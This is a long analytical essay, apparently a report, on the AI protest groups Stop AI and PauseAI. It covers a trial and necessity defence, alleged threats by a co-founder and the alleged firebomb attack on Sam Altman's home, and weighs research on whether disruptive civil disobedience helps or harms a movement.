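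The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the blockade delayed AGI by one minute. The office was closed, the police removed the obstruction the same day, and OpenAI's competitors were still working, so it may not have delayed AGI at all. If it didn't, the blockade has zero value in this calculation, and even the small risk from a chained door could count against her, because the law compares the danger an act created with the danger it avoided.

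#### Belief and responsibility

Kaufmyn's sincerity is hard to doubt. She said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences, and she continued to organise after the verdict. But the law requires her to have believed that blocking the doors was necessary to prevent the harm, not just that the harm was coming. Kirchner said on the day that the group would put their bodies on the line to try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI, which supports Kaufmyn's case on this point. The choice of a Saturday and the defendants' later talk of raising awareness weaken it.

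She also had good evidence that a reasonable person could fear extinction from AI. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. Stop AI's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, who has put the chance of AI wiping people out at 20%. This evidence doesn't show that a reasonable person would have thought it necessary to chain the doors. Most experts who share the fear have not blocked an office, and many have signed open letters instead.

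She should have easily met the requirement that she had not contributed to the emergency. She had taught engineering and computing but had not built the systems she was protesting.

### How the judge ruled

Press reports of the trial do not make clear how Begert ruled on the defence. Before the trial started, Kaufmyn did not know whether the court would let her use it. She expected the trial to take about ten days if the court allowed the defence and less time if it didn't.

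Begert probably let the jury hear at least part of the necessity argument. A judge can keep a necessity defence from the jury if the evidence is too weak to support one of its elements. But if Begert had ruled it out from the start, he would have had little reason to let Russell testify, since the dangers of AI have no bearing on whether Kaufmyn refused to leave private property. ynet also reports that the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that the jurors considered the question. Begert may still have heard the evidence and then refused to instruct the jury on necessity, in which case the jurors could not properly have acquitted her on that ground.

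Russell met more resistance in another case that spring, as an expert witness for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports that the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, sided with the defence and limited his testimony to "the risks I've found credible". Musk was accusing his former partners of wrongly turning a nonprofit into a business, and a jury could decide that without an opinion on extinction. Kaufmyn's necessity defence depended on the danger from AI, so Russell's evidence was much more relevant to her trial.

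### The Washington arrests

On 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn was due in jail, police in Washington arrested 13 people at a building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that more than 30 student activists had occupied the lobby for two hours. The police recorded the offence as unlawful entry.

The occupation was organised by the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, an anti-AI group, not by Stop AI. It was part of a month of protests in more than 20 states calling on politicians to "Dump Big Tech". The students unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs accusing OpenAI of buying senators. Raya Gupta, one of the organisers, said her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college, clean drinking water, or any real say in politics while technology companies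 kept buying elections.

Those demands involve neither a pause nor a permanent ban, and Gupta's statement did not mention extinction. The students used a tactic much like Stop AI's for a different cause. But if politicians did break with the technology companies, PauseAI and Stop AI might both find it easier to get a law passed.

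## The threat against OpenAI staff and the attack on Sam Altman's home

Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI were non-violent, but two later events led critics to link the movement with violence. In November 2025, members of Stop AI warned police that their co-founder Sam Kirchner might attack people who work on AI. In April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had used the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI, allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. No court appears to have convicted either man of a violent offence.

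### Kirchner's disappearance

According to Morgan, Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting on Sunday 16 November, apparently frustrated that Stop AI's new leader, Matthew Hall, wanted to talk less about extinction. Kirchner came back later and asked for access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner allegedly hit him several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner also told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me."

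This account comes from Hall and other members, and Kirchner does not seem to have given his own. In a public statement, Stop AI said he had accepted responsibility on the day of the assault and agreed to acknowledge it publicly. The group expelled him but stayed in touch until the evening of 20 November, and did not believe he had a weapon or any means of getting one. The next morning, members found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty, with his bicycle and camping gear gone. The group told the police and the security staff of the major AI companies that he might be a danger to himself or others.

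Just before 11 a.m. that day, the police received an emergency call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices, WIRED reported. A recording of police radio includes the suspect's name and an allegation that he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. According to Goldman, callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". OpenAI told employees to stay inside and to take off their badges when they left. One of its security managers later wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

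Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, which is hard to reconcile with those calls. The warning may have grown as people passed it on. Hall was afraid that Kirchner might get a weapon, while police said over the radio that he might already have bought several. City Journal, an American magazine, later wrote that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to let him buy a weapon with the group's funds. Stop AI's statement mentions only a refusal to give him access to the money, and a fear after the assault that he might arm himself.

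Hall spent two and a half weeks looking for Kirchner in the hills and alleys of the Bay Area, according to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*. He worried that Kirchner might turn to violence or come to harm himself. Members blamed the loss of the Altman subpoena on Kirchner's absence from the hearing where the court had been due to discuss it.

Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, according to the ynet article *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (קאהאן, 2026), and nobody appears to have reported finding him since. The known warrant for his arrest concerns the missed hearing. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged him over the alleged assault or threats. The article's headline describes activists preparing for war, which does not fit a group that had reported its own co-founder to the police.

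### How Stop AI responded

Stop AI ended its public statement by telling Kirchner that it cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. It then added, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the slogan was inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid that Kirchner might attack them, and said that his time working on AI issues had to be over. Another reader assumed the remark about the line meant only that he hadn't harmed anyone, although the group itself had said that he hit Hall. It was reasonable to try to coax back a missing man who might be dangerous, but the slogan didn't help.

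PauseAI and PauseAI US both condemned Kirchner's conduct and stressed that they had no connection with Stop AI.

For its last public event of 2025, Stop AI held a vigil at City Hall instead of outside a company. Members carried lanterns and prayed for the protection of every human life, including those of people who work at AI companies. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group was trying to build a healthier internal culture, with mentoring from members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, who emphasize looking after each other. By April 2026 five people shared the leadership. The group kept its commitment to civil disobedience.

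Its messages also became less frightening. Stop AI had once carried a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All", and Kaufmyn now said that the message should not be "all doom". But this change had begun before the alleged assault and was part of what Kirchner objected to, so the episode can't fully explain it.

Remmelt Ellen, who advises the group, wrote on X that an early activist had suffered a mental health crisis and asked people to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. The request is consistent with Ellen's own argument that extinction is nearly certain, because that argument allows that it could take centuries.

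### The removal of both founders

On 14 April 2026, four days after the attack on Altman's home, Stop AI wrote on X that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. Morgan had already reported in February that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, so the group did not make up the break after the attack, though it had an obvious reason to distance itself from controversial people that week. It is less clear whether he resigned or the group forced him out. There is no sign that his departure was related to violence, and the group was unfair to him in mentioning the two removals together, without explanation, while reaffirming its commitment to non-violence.

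The August date also means Reichstadter had left before he began his hunger strike outside Anthropic on 1 September. Gazetteer SF was therefore wrong to later describe him as affiliated with the group, but the mistake is understandable because he still faced charges and appeared in public alongside its members. Stop AI also took part in the Stop the AI Race march that he joined in March 2026, according to Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders. He is best described as a co-founder and former member who still campaigns alongside the group.

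### The attack on Altman's home

The most detailed public account of the allegations against Moreno-Gama is *Criminal Complaint*, which FBI agent Villalobos (2026) swore on 13 April to obtain an arrest warrant. At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, Moreno-Gama allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and nobody reported an injury. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

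According to Villalobos, the document has three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", Moreno-Gama apparently wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example. He also listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second is about "our impending extinction", and the third is a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama seems to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day.

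If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, it is strong evidence of his motive. But a complaint only has to show probable cause, and Villalobos acknowledges leaving out facts that weren't needed to show it. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) includes the usual reminder that Moreno-Gama is presumed innocent. It also quotes U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian as saying his office would treat the attacks as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

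Moreno-Gama faces separate federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted damage to property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The "firearm" appears to be the firebomb, since the legal definition includes incendiary devices. Two days after the attack, a hotel housekeeper also found an actual gun in a room registered to him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). He faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in state court, where he could be sentenced to 19 years to life, according to Newsday (2026).

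His lawyers and the prosecutors disagree most about his state of mind. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes his public defender, Diamond Ward, calling the case "a property crime at best". Ward said he had been in an acute mental health crisis. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said there was no evidence of mental illness and that he had understood what he believed to be his mission. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a person with delusions can still plan carefully.

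By July, some evidence supported the defence's account. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a court heard Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, which allows treatment instead of a criminal trial. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The diagnosis does not prove that he was psychotic that night. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there was enough evidence for a trial. Neither case appears to have reached a verdict by late 2026.

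The police have also considered whether he had help. Maxwell reports that in June they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend could have made it without knowing about his plans.

### Moreno-Gama's contact with the two groups

Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had joined its public chat server on Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they thought was ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI US organised its volunteers outside that server.

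Goldman quotes a message from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The message sounds ominous after the attack, but a moderator reading it beforehand could easily have taken it as encouragement to join a protest.

PauseAI banned him once it heard about the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as usually happens after a ban, but PauseAI stopped the deletion when it realised investigators might need them. That was the right decision, and deleting them all would have looked like a cover-up.

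He had also visited Stop AI's public forum several months before the attack. The group says he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped using the forum.

Both groups seem to have enforced their rules, and neither the question nor the ambiguous message would have given the police much to act on. But strict rules can drive away a person who is thinking about violence before anyone has tried to talk him out of it. Moderators could reduce this problem by privately asking such a person what is wrong, while still keeping the subject off the forum. Stop AI was in a much better position to notice a change in Kirchner, because its members knew him well.

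In its statement, PauseAI condemned the attack and promised to keep moderating its spaces, but announced no new rules. In its later essay on respectful dialogue, PauseAI rejected the label "doomers" and called a pause "entirely achievable", but still quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades. PauseAI was therefore trying to give frightened people more hope without playing down the danger. It took this concern with tone further that summer, when it broke with Elmore over how she talked about people at AI companies.

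Stop AI said its current leaders were committed to non-violence "in both actions and statements". Sizemore told Goldman that some members worried about people associating them with the attack. She thought the attack made their work more important, because non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

### The dispute over responsibility

Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks groups like PauseAI and Stop AI share responsibility for the consequences of their warnings. She told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She cited Elmore as someone who never advocates violence but keeps "raising the stakes about doom". She saw the lockdown at OpenAI as an ignored warning sign.

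PauseAI called it opportunistic to use the attack to discredit a peaceful movement. Mauro Lubrano also thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the existence of such groups. He recommends engaging with their concerns and compares the groups to the Luddites, English textile workers who attacked machines in the 19th century after nobody listened to their objections. If he is right, treating every critic of AI as a potential terrorist could make violence more likely.

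Lubrano's distinction does not fully answer Weiss-Blatt, because a group can seek regulation by lawful means and still frighten a follower into violence. But her argument leaves out whether the groups' warnings are true, which affects how much blame the groups deserve. If there is a real chance that AI will kill everyone, keeping quiet would be dangerous too. Activists would then be responsible for describing the risk accurately and discouraging violence, but no one could reasonably expect them to stop mentioning the risk.

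By that standard, Stop AI is more at fault than PauseAI, because it put the risk of extinction above 99% without good evidence. It is much less clear that this figure influenced Moreno-Gama, because he is known to have spent far longer on PauseAI's server and could have read similar predictions in many other places.

### Fear of extinction or breaking the law?

Weiss-Blatt's explanation is about what the groups say. A different explanation is that breaking the law for a cause makes further lawbreaking easier, so a person might move from blocking doors to attacking people. This explanation would apply to Stop AI but not to PauseAI.

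Moreno-Gama's case offers little support for this second explanation, because there is no public evidence that he ever took part in a blockade or any other illegal protest. Other people's lawbreaking could still have inspired him. Kirchner fits the explanation better, since he had blocked OpenAI several times before he allegedly gave up on non-violence. But Kaufmyn and Reichstadter took part in the same blockade in February 2025, shared his fear of extinction and also faced trial, and neither has turned to violence. Kirchner's fear may have been more intense or more personal. Friends said he had become consumed by the idea that AI would hurt or kill his sister.

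Fear of extinction appears in both cases, which seems to support Weiss-Blatt, but this doesn't show how often that fear leads to violence. Anyone who attacks an AI executive to prevent extinction must already believe that extinction is a danger. People can also attack over AI for other reasons. Kahan mentions shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis councillor, where the attacker left a note objecting to data centres.

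Suppose, hypothetically, that 100,000 people believe AI will soon kill everyone and two of them become violent. If one would have become violent over another grievance, the belief has doubled the number of violent people in the group. If both would have, the belief hasn't changed the number, though it may have changed who the victims were. An observer would see the same two cases either way, so researchers would need to compare believers with similar people who had never heard the warnings.

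Mental illness makes the causes even harder to separate. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, psychosis might explain why he acted when thousands of other frightened people did not, and warnings about AI might explain why he chose Altman.

Sizemore's claim that organising prevents violence has the same weakness as Weiss-Blatt's claim that rhetoric causes it. Kirchner had helped to found a non-violent group, and Moreno-Gama had come across two. Both could have protested peacefully but allegedly turned to violence anyway. However, nobody can count the people who would have become violent if they had not found a group to join.

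Neither explanation has much to do with whether a halt should be temporary or permanent, since supporters of either can believe that time is running out. Kirchner reportedly lost confidence that non-violence would work in time, and a supporter of a pause could lose that confidence too.

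## What research on protest says about breaking the law

Stop AI hopes to get 3.5% of Americans protesting peacefully and plans to recruit them through civil disobedience as well as ordinary protests. The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard who studies non-violent campaigns against governments.

### The 3.5% rule

Chenoweth and Maria Stephan gathered data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupying power or break away from a state. As Matthews (2020) recounts in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, Chenoweth later looked at how many people had joined each campaign and found that none had failed once at least 3.5% of the population took part. This became the 3.5% rule. According to Commons Library, the percentage refers to turnout at a campaign's largest event, not to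 everyone who ever took part.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extends the data to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 565 had ended. A campaign counts as a success if it caused a government to fall or a territory to become independent within a year of the campaign's peak.

| Outcome | Non-violent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
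| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Stop AI is right that non-violent campaigns have succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. But their success rate has fallen from 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% since 2010. Average peak participation has also fallen, from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Chenoweth thinks recent movements rely too much on demonstrations and neglect strikes and mass civil disobedience.

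In the 2020 paper *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth also warns activists that the figure describes past campaigns and is not necessarily a recipe for future ones. Most of the non-violent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5%, and a non-violent movement in Bahrain failed between 2011 and 2014 with more than 6% of the population taking part. In Krugman's 2025 interview, *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*, Chenoweth cites an armed rebellion in Brunei in the 1960s, which failed although about 4% of the population joined it.

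None of the campaigns in the original data seems to have aimed for 3.5%. They reached it after building support in other ways, and Chenoweth suspects that each large crowd had many more sympathisers who stayed at home. A group that concentrated on turnout might reach 3.5% without that wider support.

A perfect record can also mislead when there are few cases. If 20 campaigns had passed the threshold and none had failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The turnout figures are uncertain too. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) points out that the researchers had to trust accounts of very different movements in different languages and kinds of media.

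### From toppling governments to banning a technology

Matthews was writing about Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that adopted the rule before Stop AI did. The original data include no non-violent campaigns from the United States or Britain, and none that sought a policy change in a liberal Western democracy. In a 2016 interview, Chenoweth said "we don't know yet" whether campaigns for goals such as economic reform or indigenous rights succeed at similar rates.

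Stop AI tries to close this gap by calling the American government tyrannical because it refuses to protect people from AI. Even if that were fair, the finding wouldn't apply. Large campaigns bring down rulers mainly because the people who keep a ruler in power stop cooperating. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the unions threatened a general strike by morning, and Chenoweth thinks this persuaded the generals that the plan would fail. An elected government under pressure to change a policy can relieve that pressure more easily. Matthews notes that it can adopt some of a movement's demands or offer the movement's leaders positions.

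A ban on AI probably depends most on the cooperation of engineers, chip manufacturers and the companies that supply power to data centres. If a few hundred leading researchers refused to build more powerful models, they might slow OpenAI down more than a million marchers would. Persuading such people to refuse is a reasonable strategy, but the share of the population that protests is a poor measure of its progress.

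A ban also has to last, and New Zealand's experience with oil is discouraging. The country stopped issuing new permits for offshore oil and gas exploration in 2018. In September 2019 about 170,000 people there, 3.5% of the population, joined a climate strike, and the local branch of Greenpeace declared this "enough to change our world". Parliament repealed the ban in 2025. A one-day strike is a weak test of a rule about sustained campaigns, but passing the 3.5% threshold evidently did not protect a policy that most of the marchers would have wanted to keep.

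### Twelve million Americans

In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. Stop AI announced that at least six people would risk arrest at its February 2025 blockade. The July 2026 march through San Francisco, which another group appears to have organised, drew only hundreds.

Much larger movements have fallen short of the threshold. Harvard Kennedy School reports an estimate of 2 million to 4.8 million people, or 0.6% to 1.4% of the population, at the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025. Those protests were among the largest in American history, and Stop AI would need at least two and a half times as many people to reach the threshold.

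Turnout is a much bigger obstacle for Stop AI than public opinion. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, 30% of American adults, or about 80 million people, said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Stop AI would reach its target if 15% of them protested. The survey also found that 17%, or about 45 million people, said the same of AI at the level of human experts, which is closer to AGI. More than a quarter of that group would have to protest.

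PauseAI can also draw support from people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. The survey is less informative about support for either group's full programme, which would also restrict much less capable models.

Time is also short by Stop AI's own forecast, since Chenoweth says the average successful campaign takes a few years.

### Did Just Stop Oil win?

Stop AI also cites Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads and oil depots from 2022 to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. Stop AI says that the group, with far less than 1% of the population, "successfully pressured the UK parliament" into issuing no more licences, and concludes that roadblocks and barricades work.

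The policy changed after the Labour Party won the July 2024 general election with a manifesto that promised no licences to explore new fields. Parliament did not vote for the change under pressure from protesters. In 2023 the Conservative government, which Just Stop Oil disrupted for more than two years, had promised more than 100 new licences and made it a crime in many circumstances to lock oneself to a building during a protest.

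Just Stop Oil may have influenced Labour by keeping oil in the news. But Labour opposed Cambo, a large new oil field, in 2021, before the group existed, and Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, publicly criticised the group's tactics. The protests probably weren't necessary for the new policy, although they may have made it harder for Labour to drop. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, which analysed news coverage and opinion surveys, found that the group gained considerable visibility but otherwise had limited success.

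Activists can easily mistake visibility for success. Matthews describes a study of American students in the 1980s who built replica shantytowns on campus to make their colleges sell investments linked to apartheid South Africa. The tactic spread quickly because it got attention, although the students who copied it had no good evidence that it worked. Colleges with shantytowns sold their investments more slowly than colleges without them, but the tactic may not have caused the delay, since colleges that resisted selling may have drawn more shantytowns.

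The Just Stop Oil demand that Labour adopted was also milder than Stop AI's. Labour promised not to revoke existing licences, so companies could keep pumping oil from fields they already had. This is closer to PauseAI's proposal, which would also leave existing models alone.

### How disruption affects support

Experiments give better evidence about cause and effect than the history of a single campaign. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) reported six in *The activist's dilemma*, with 3,399 participants according to Psyciencia. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property than when they protested more moderately. This held for causes on the left and right, including animal rights and opposition to abortion. The main reason was that participants identified less with activists who used such tactics. The same tactics may also attract attention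 and put pressure on institutions, which is the dilemma in the title.

A larger experiment tested a tactic close to Stop AI's own. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* measured how 8,001 French people reacted to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who saw the more extreme protests were less supportive of the activists and of climate policies such as a carbon tax, and less willing to join the climate movement. These effects grew as the protests became more extreme.

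Other researchers agree that disruption makes activists unpopular, but have not found that it damages their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. Reading about the blockade reduced support for the activists but apparently not for the wider climate movement. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) similarly found that people disliked obstructive protests but did not become significantly less supportive of the activists' goals.

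These results conflict less than they seem to, because a study of 511 people can easily miss a small effect that would show up among 8,001. The French result is therefore a good reason to think disruption can slightly harm a cause, at least in the short term.

### The radical flank effect

A group that makes itself unpopular could still help its more moderate allies. The radical flank effect is the way a movement's more extreme groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones. PauseAI might look reasonable beside Stop AI, but people might also confuse the two and turn against both.

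Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms and less meat-eating, or an end to all use of animal products. The researchers varied the group's tactics separately, so that it either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and office entrances, poured blood on streets and in some cases advocated violence. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The table shows average support for each group on the study's scale.

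| What the researchers changed | Support for the first group | Support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics, from moderate to radical | Fell from 3.94 to 2.99 | Rose from 5.01 to 5.25 |
| Agenda, from moderate to radical | Fell from 4.46 to 2.53 | About 5.1 either way |

Radical tactics made the moderate group slightly more popular, while a radical agenda made almost no difference. The second experiment, about climate groups, had the same pattern. Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 points, a small change compared with the differences between participants.

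PauseAI and Stop AI differ in both tactics and agenda. If these results carry over, Stop AI's blockades might make a pause look more moderate, but its demand for a permanent ban would not. The demand could also reduce support for Stop AI more than the blockades do, since in the animal rights experiment a radical agenda reduced support for the group about twice as much as radical tactics did. The loss may be smaller for AI, because few people are attached to the idea of superintelligence, while most people eat meat.

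Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes the contrast obvious. Outside an experiment, opponents can try to persuade people that the two groups are the same. That would be easy with PauseAI and Stop AI, because Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI and journalists often write about the groups together. The contrast might also be weaker, because Stop AI's sit-ins are much milder than the radical tactics in the experiments.

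### The motorway survey

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists spent a week climbing onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, to stop traffic. The research group Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people both before and after the protests. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased most tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

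The survey had no comparison group that had missed the protests, and a United Nations climate summit was taking place at the same time. People who followed the news closely that fortnight may have heard more about Just Stop Oil and also warmed to environmental groups because of the summit. Social Change Lab replies that the summit should also have affected support for climate policies, but awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to support for Friends of the Earth and not to support for those policies. This makes the summit a less likely explanation, but people who were already warming to environmental groups may still have paid more attention to the protests.

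Friends of the Earth gained supporters, but there was no sign that Just Stop Oil's protests had won people over to Friends of the Earth's policies. If anything, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, though this could have been due to chance. More donors and volunteers would help PauseAI, but its aim is to secure a treaty.

### PauseAI's distance from Stop AI

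The French experiment found no benefit for a more moderate group. An Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, *They're going too far*, suggests one reason why results vary. It found that a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them.

This research supports PauseAI's decision to keep away from Stop AI. PauseAI benefits by disapproving of blockades if they make it look reasonable by contrast, and distance should limit the damage if they hurt the whole movement. But the evidence does not show that PauseAI has to keep condemning Stop AI. The moderate groups in Simpson and colleagues' experiments gained support without saying anything about the radicals.

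The case for distance is even stronger when violence is involved. In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, Chenoweth and Schock (2017) compared 106 mostly non-violent campaigns and found that simultaneous armed struggles did not help them and may have harmed them indirectly. Experimental results are less clear. In *The Radical Flank*, a violent flank increased support for the moderates in a British study of 485 people, but only reduced support for the radicals in an American study of 455 people. An armed rebellion is very different from one man's firebomb attack, but these findings don't give PauseAI a good reason to tolerate violence. Both groups were right, practically as well as morally, to condemn the attack on Altman's home.

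For now, Stop AI is probably too obscure to raise or lower PauseAI's popularity much. In the experiments, every participant read about the radical group, and 92% of people in the motorway survey said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. If 5% of the public had heard of Stop AI and reacted like the participants in Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment, average support for PauseAI would rise by only 0.2 points. The effect could be much larger among politicians and AI researchers, who are more likely to know both groups, but none of these studies tested politicians, AI researchers or protests about AI.

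### Is arrest worth the risk?

Stop AI wants civil disobedience to bring in millions of people, but the French experiment suggests that disruption makes people less willing to join. A small group can still grow while its average popularity falls, because it needs only a few enthusiastic recruits. There was a hint of this in the motorway survey. Among people who already identified with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to be more supportive of climate policies, while sceptics who knew more tended to be less supportive. Blockades might therefore take Stop AI from dozens of members to hundreds, but they seem a poor way to reach 12 million.

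Stop AI's choice of target may limit the backlash. Social Change Lab found no fall in support for climate policies after an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign against oil depots, and suspected this was because depots matter less to ordinary people than motorways do. Access to OpenAI's front door on a Saturday matters to them even less. But a protest that inconveniences nobody may also attract less of the attention that Stop AI mainly hopes to gain.

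The best argument for risking arrest is that activists may not need to be popular. If most Americans already oppose building superhuman AI before it is safe, a movement could gain more by making politicians deal with the subject than by winning over the remaining minority. Kaufmyn's jail term got her onto a national news programme, but Reichstadter's hunger strike and PauseAI's London march, both legal, also attracted coverage. To justify blockades, Stop AI would need evidence that arrests bring attention it couldn't get legally.

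Members could also face much longer sentences than Kaufmyn's 14 days. In July 2024 a British judge sentenced five people who had planned the motorway protests to four or five years in prison each, though an appeal court later shortened the sentences. A member who is jailed for years can't organise anything outside prison, which matters a great deal if AGI is close.

Stop AI admits that peaceful civil disobedience may not work, but says it is "worth trying if we are all going to die." This is a good argument if failed blockades don't harm the cause. But if the French result carries over to AI, each blockade that people hear about could slightly reduce support for both a ban and a pause.
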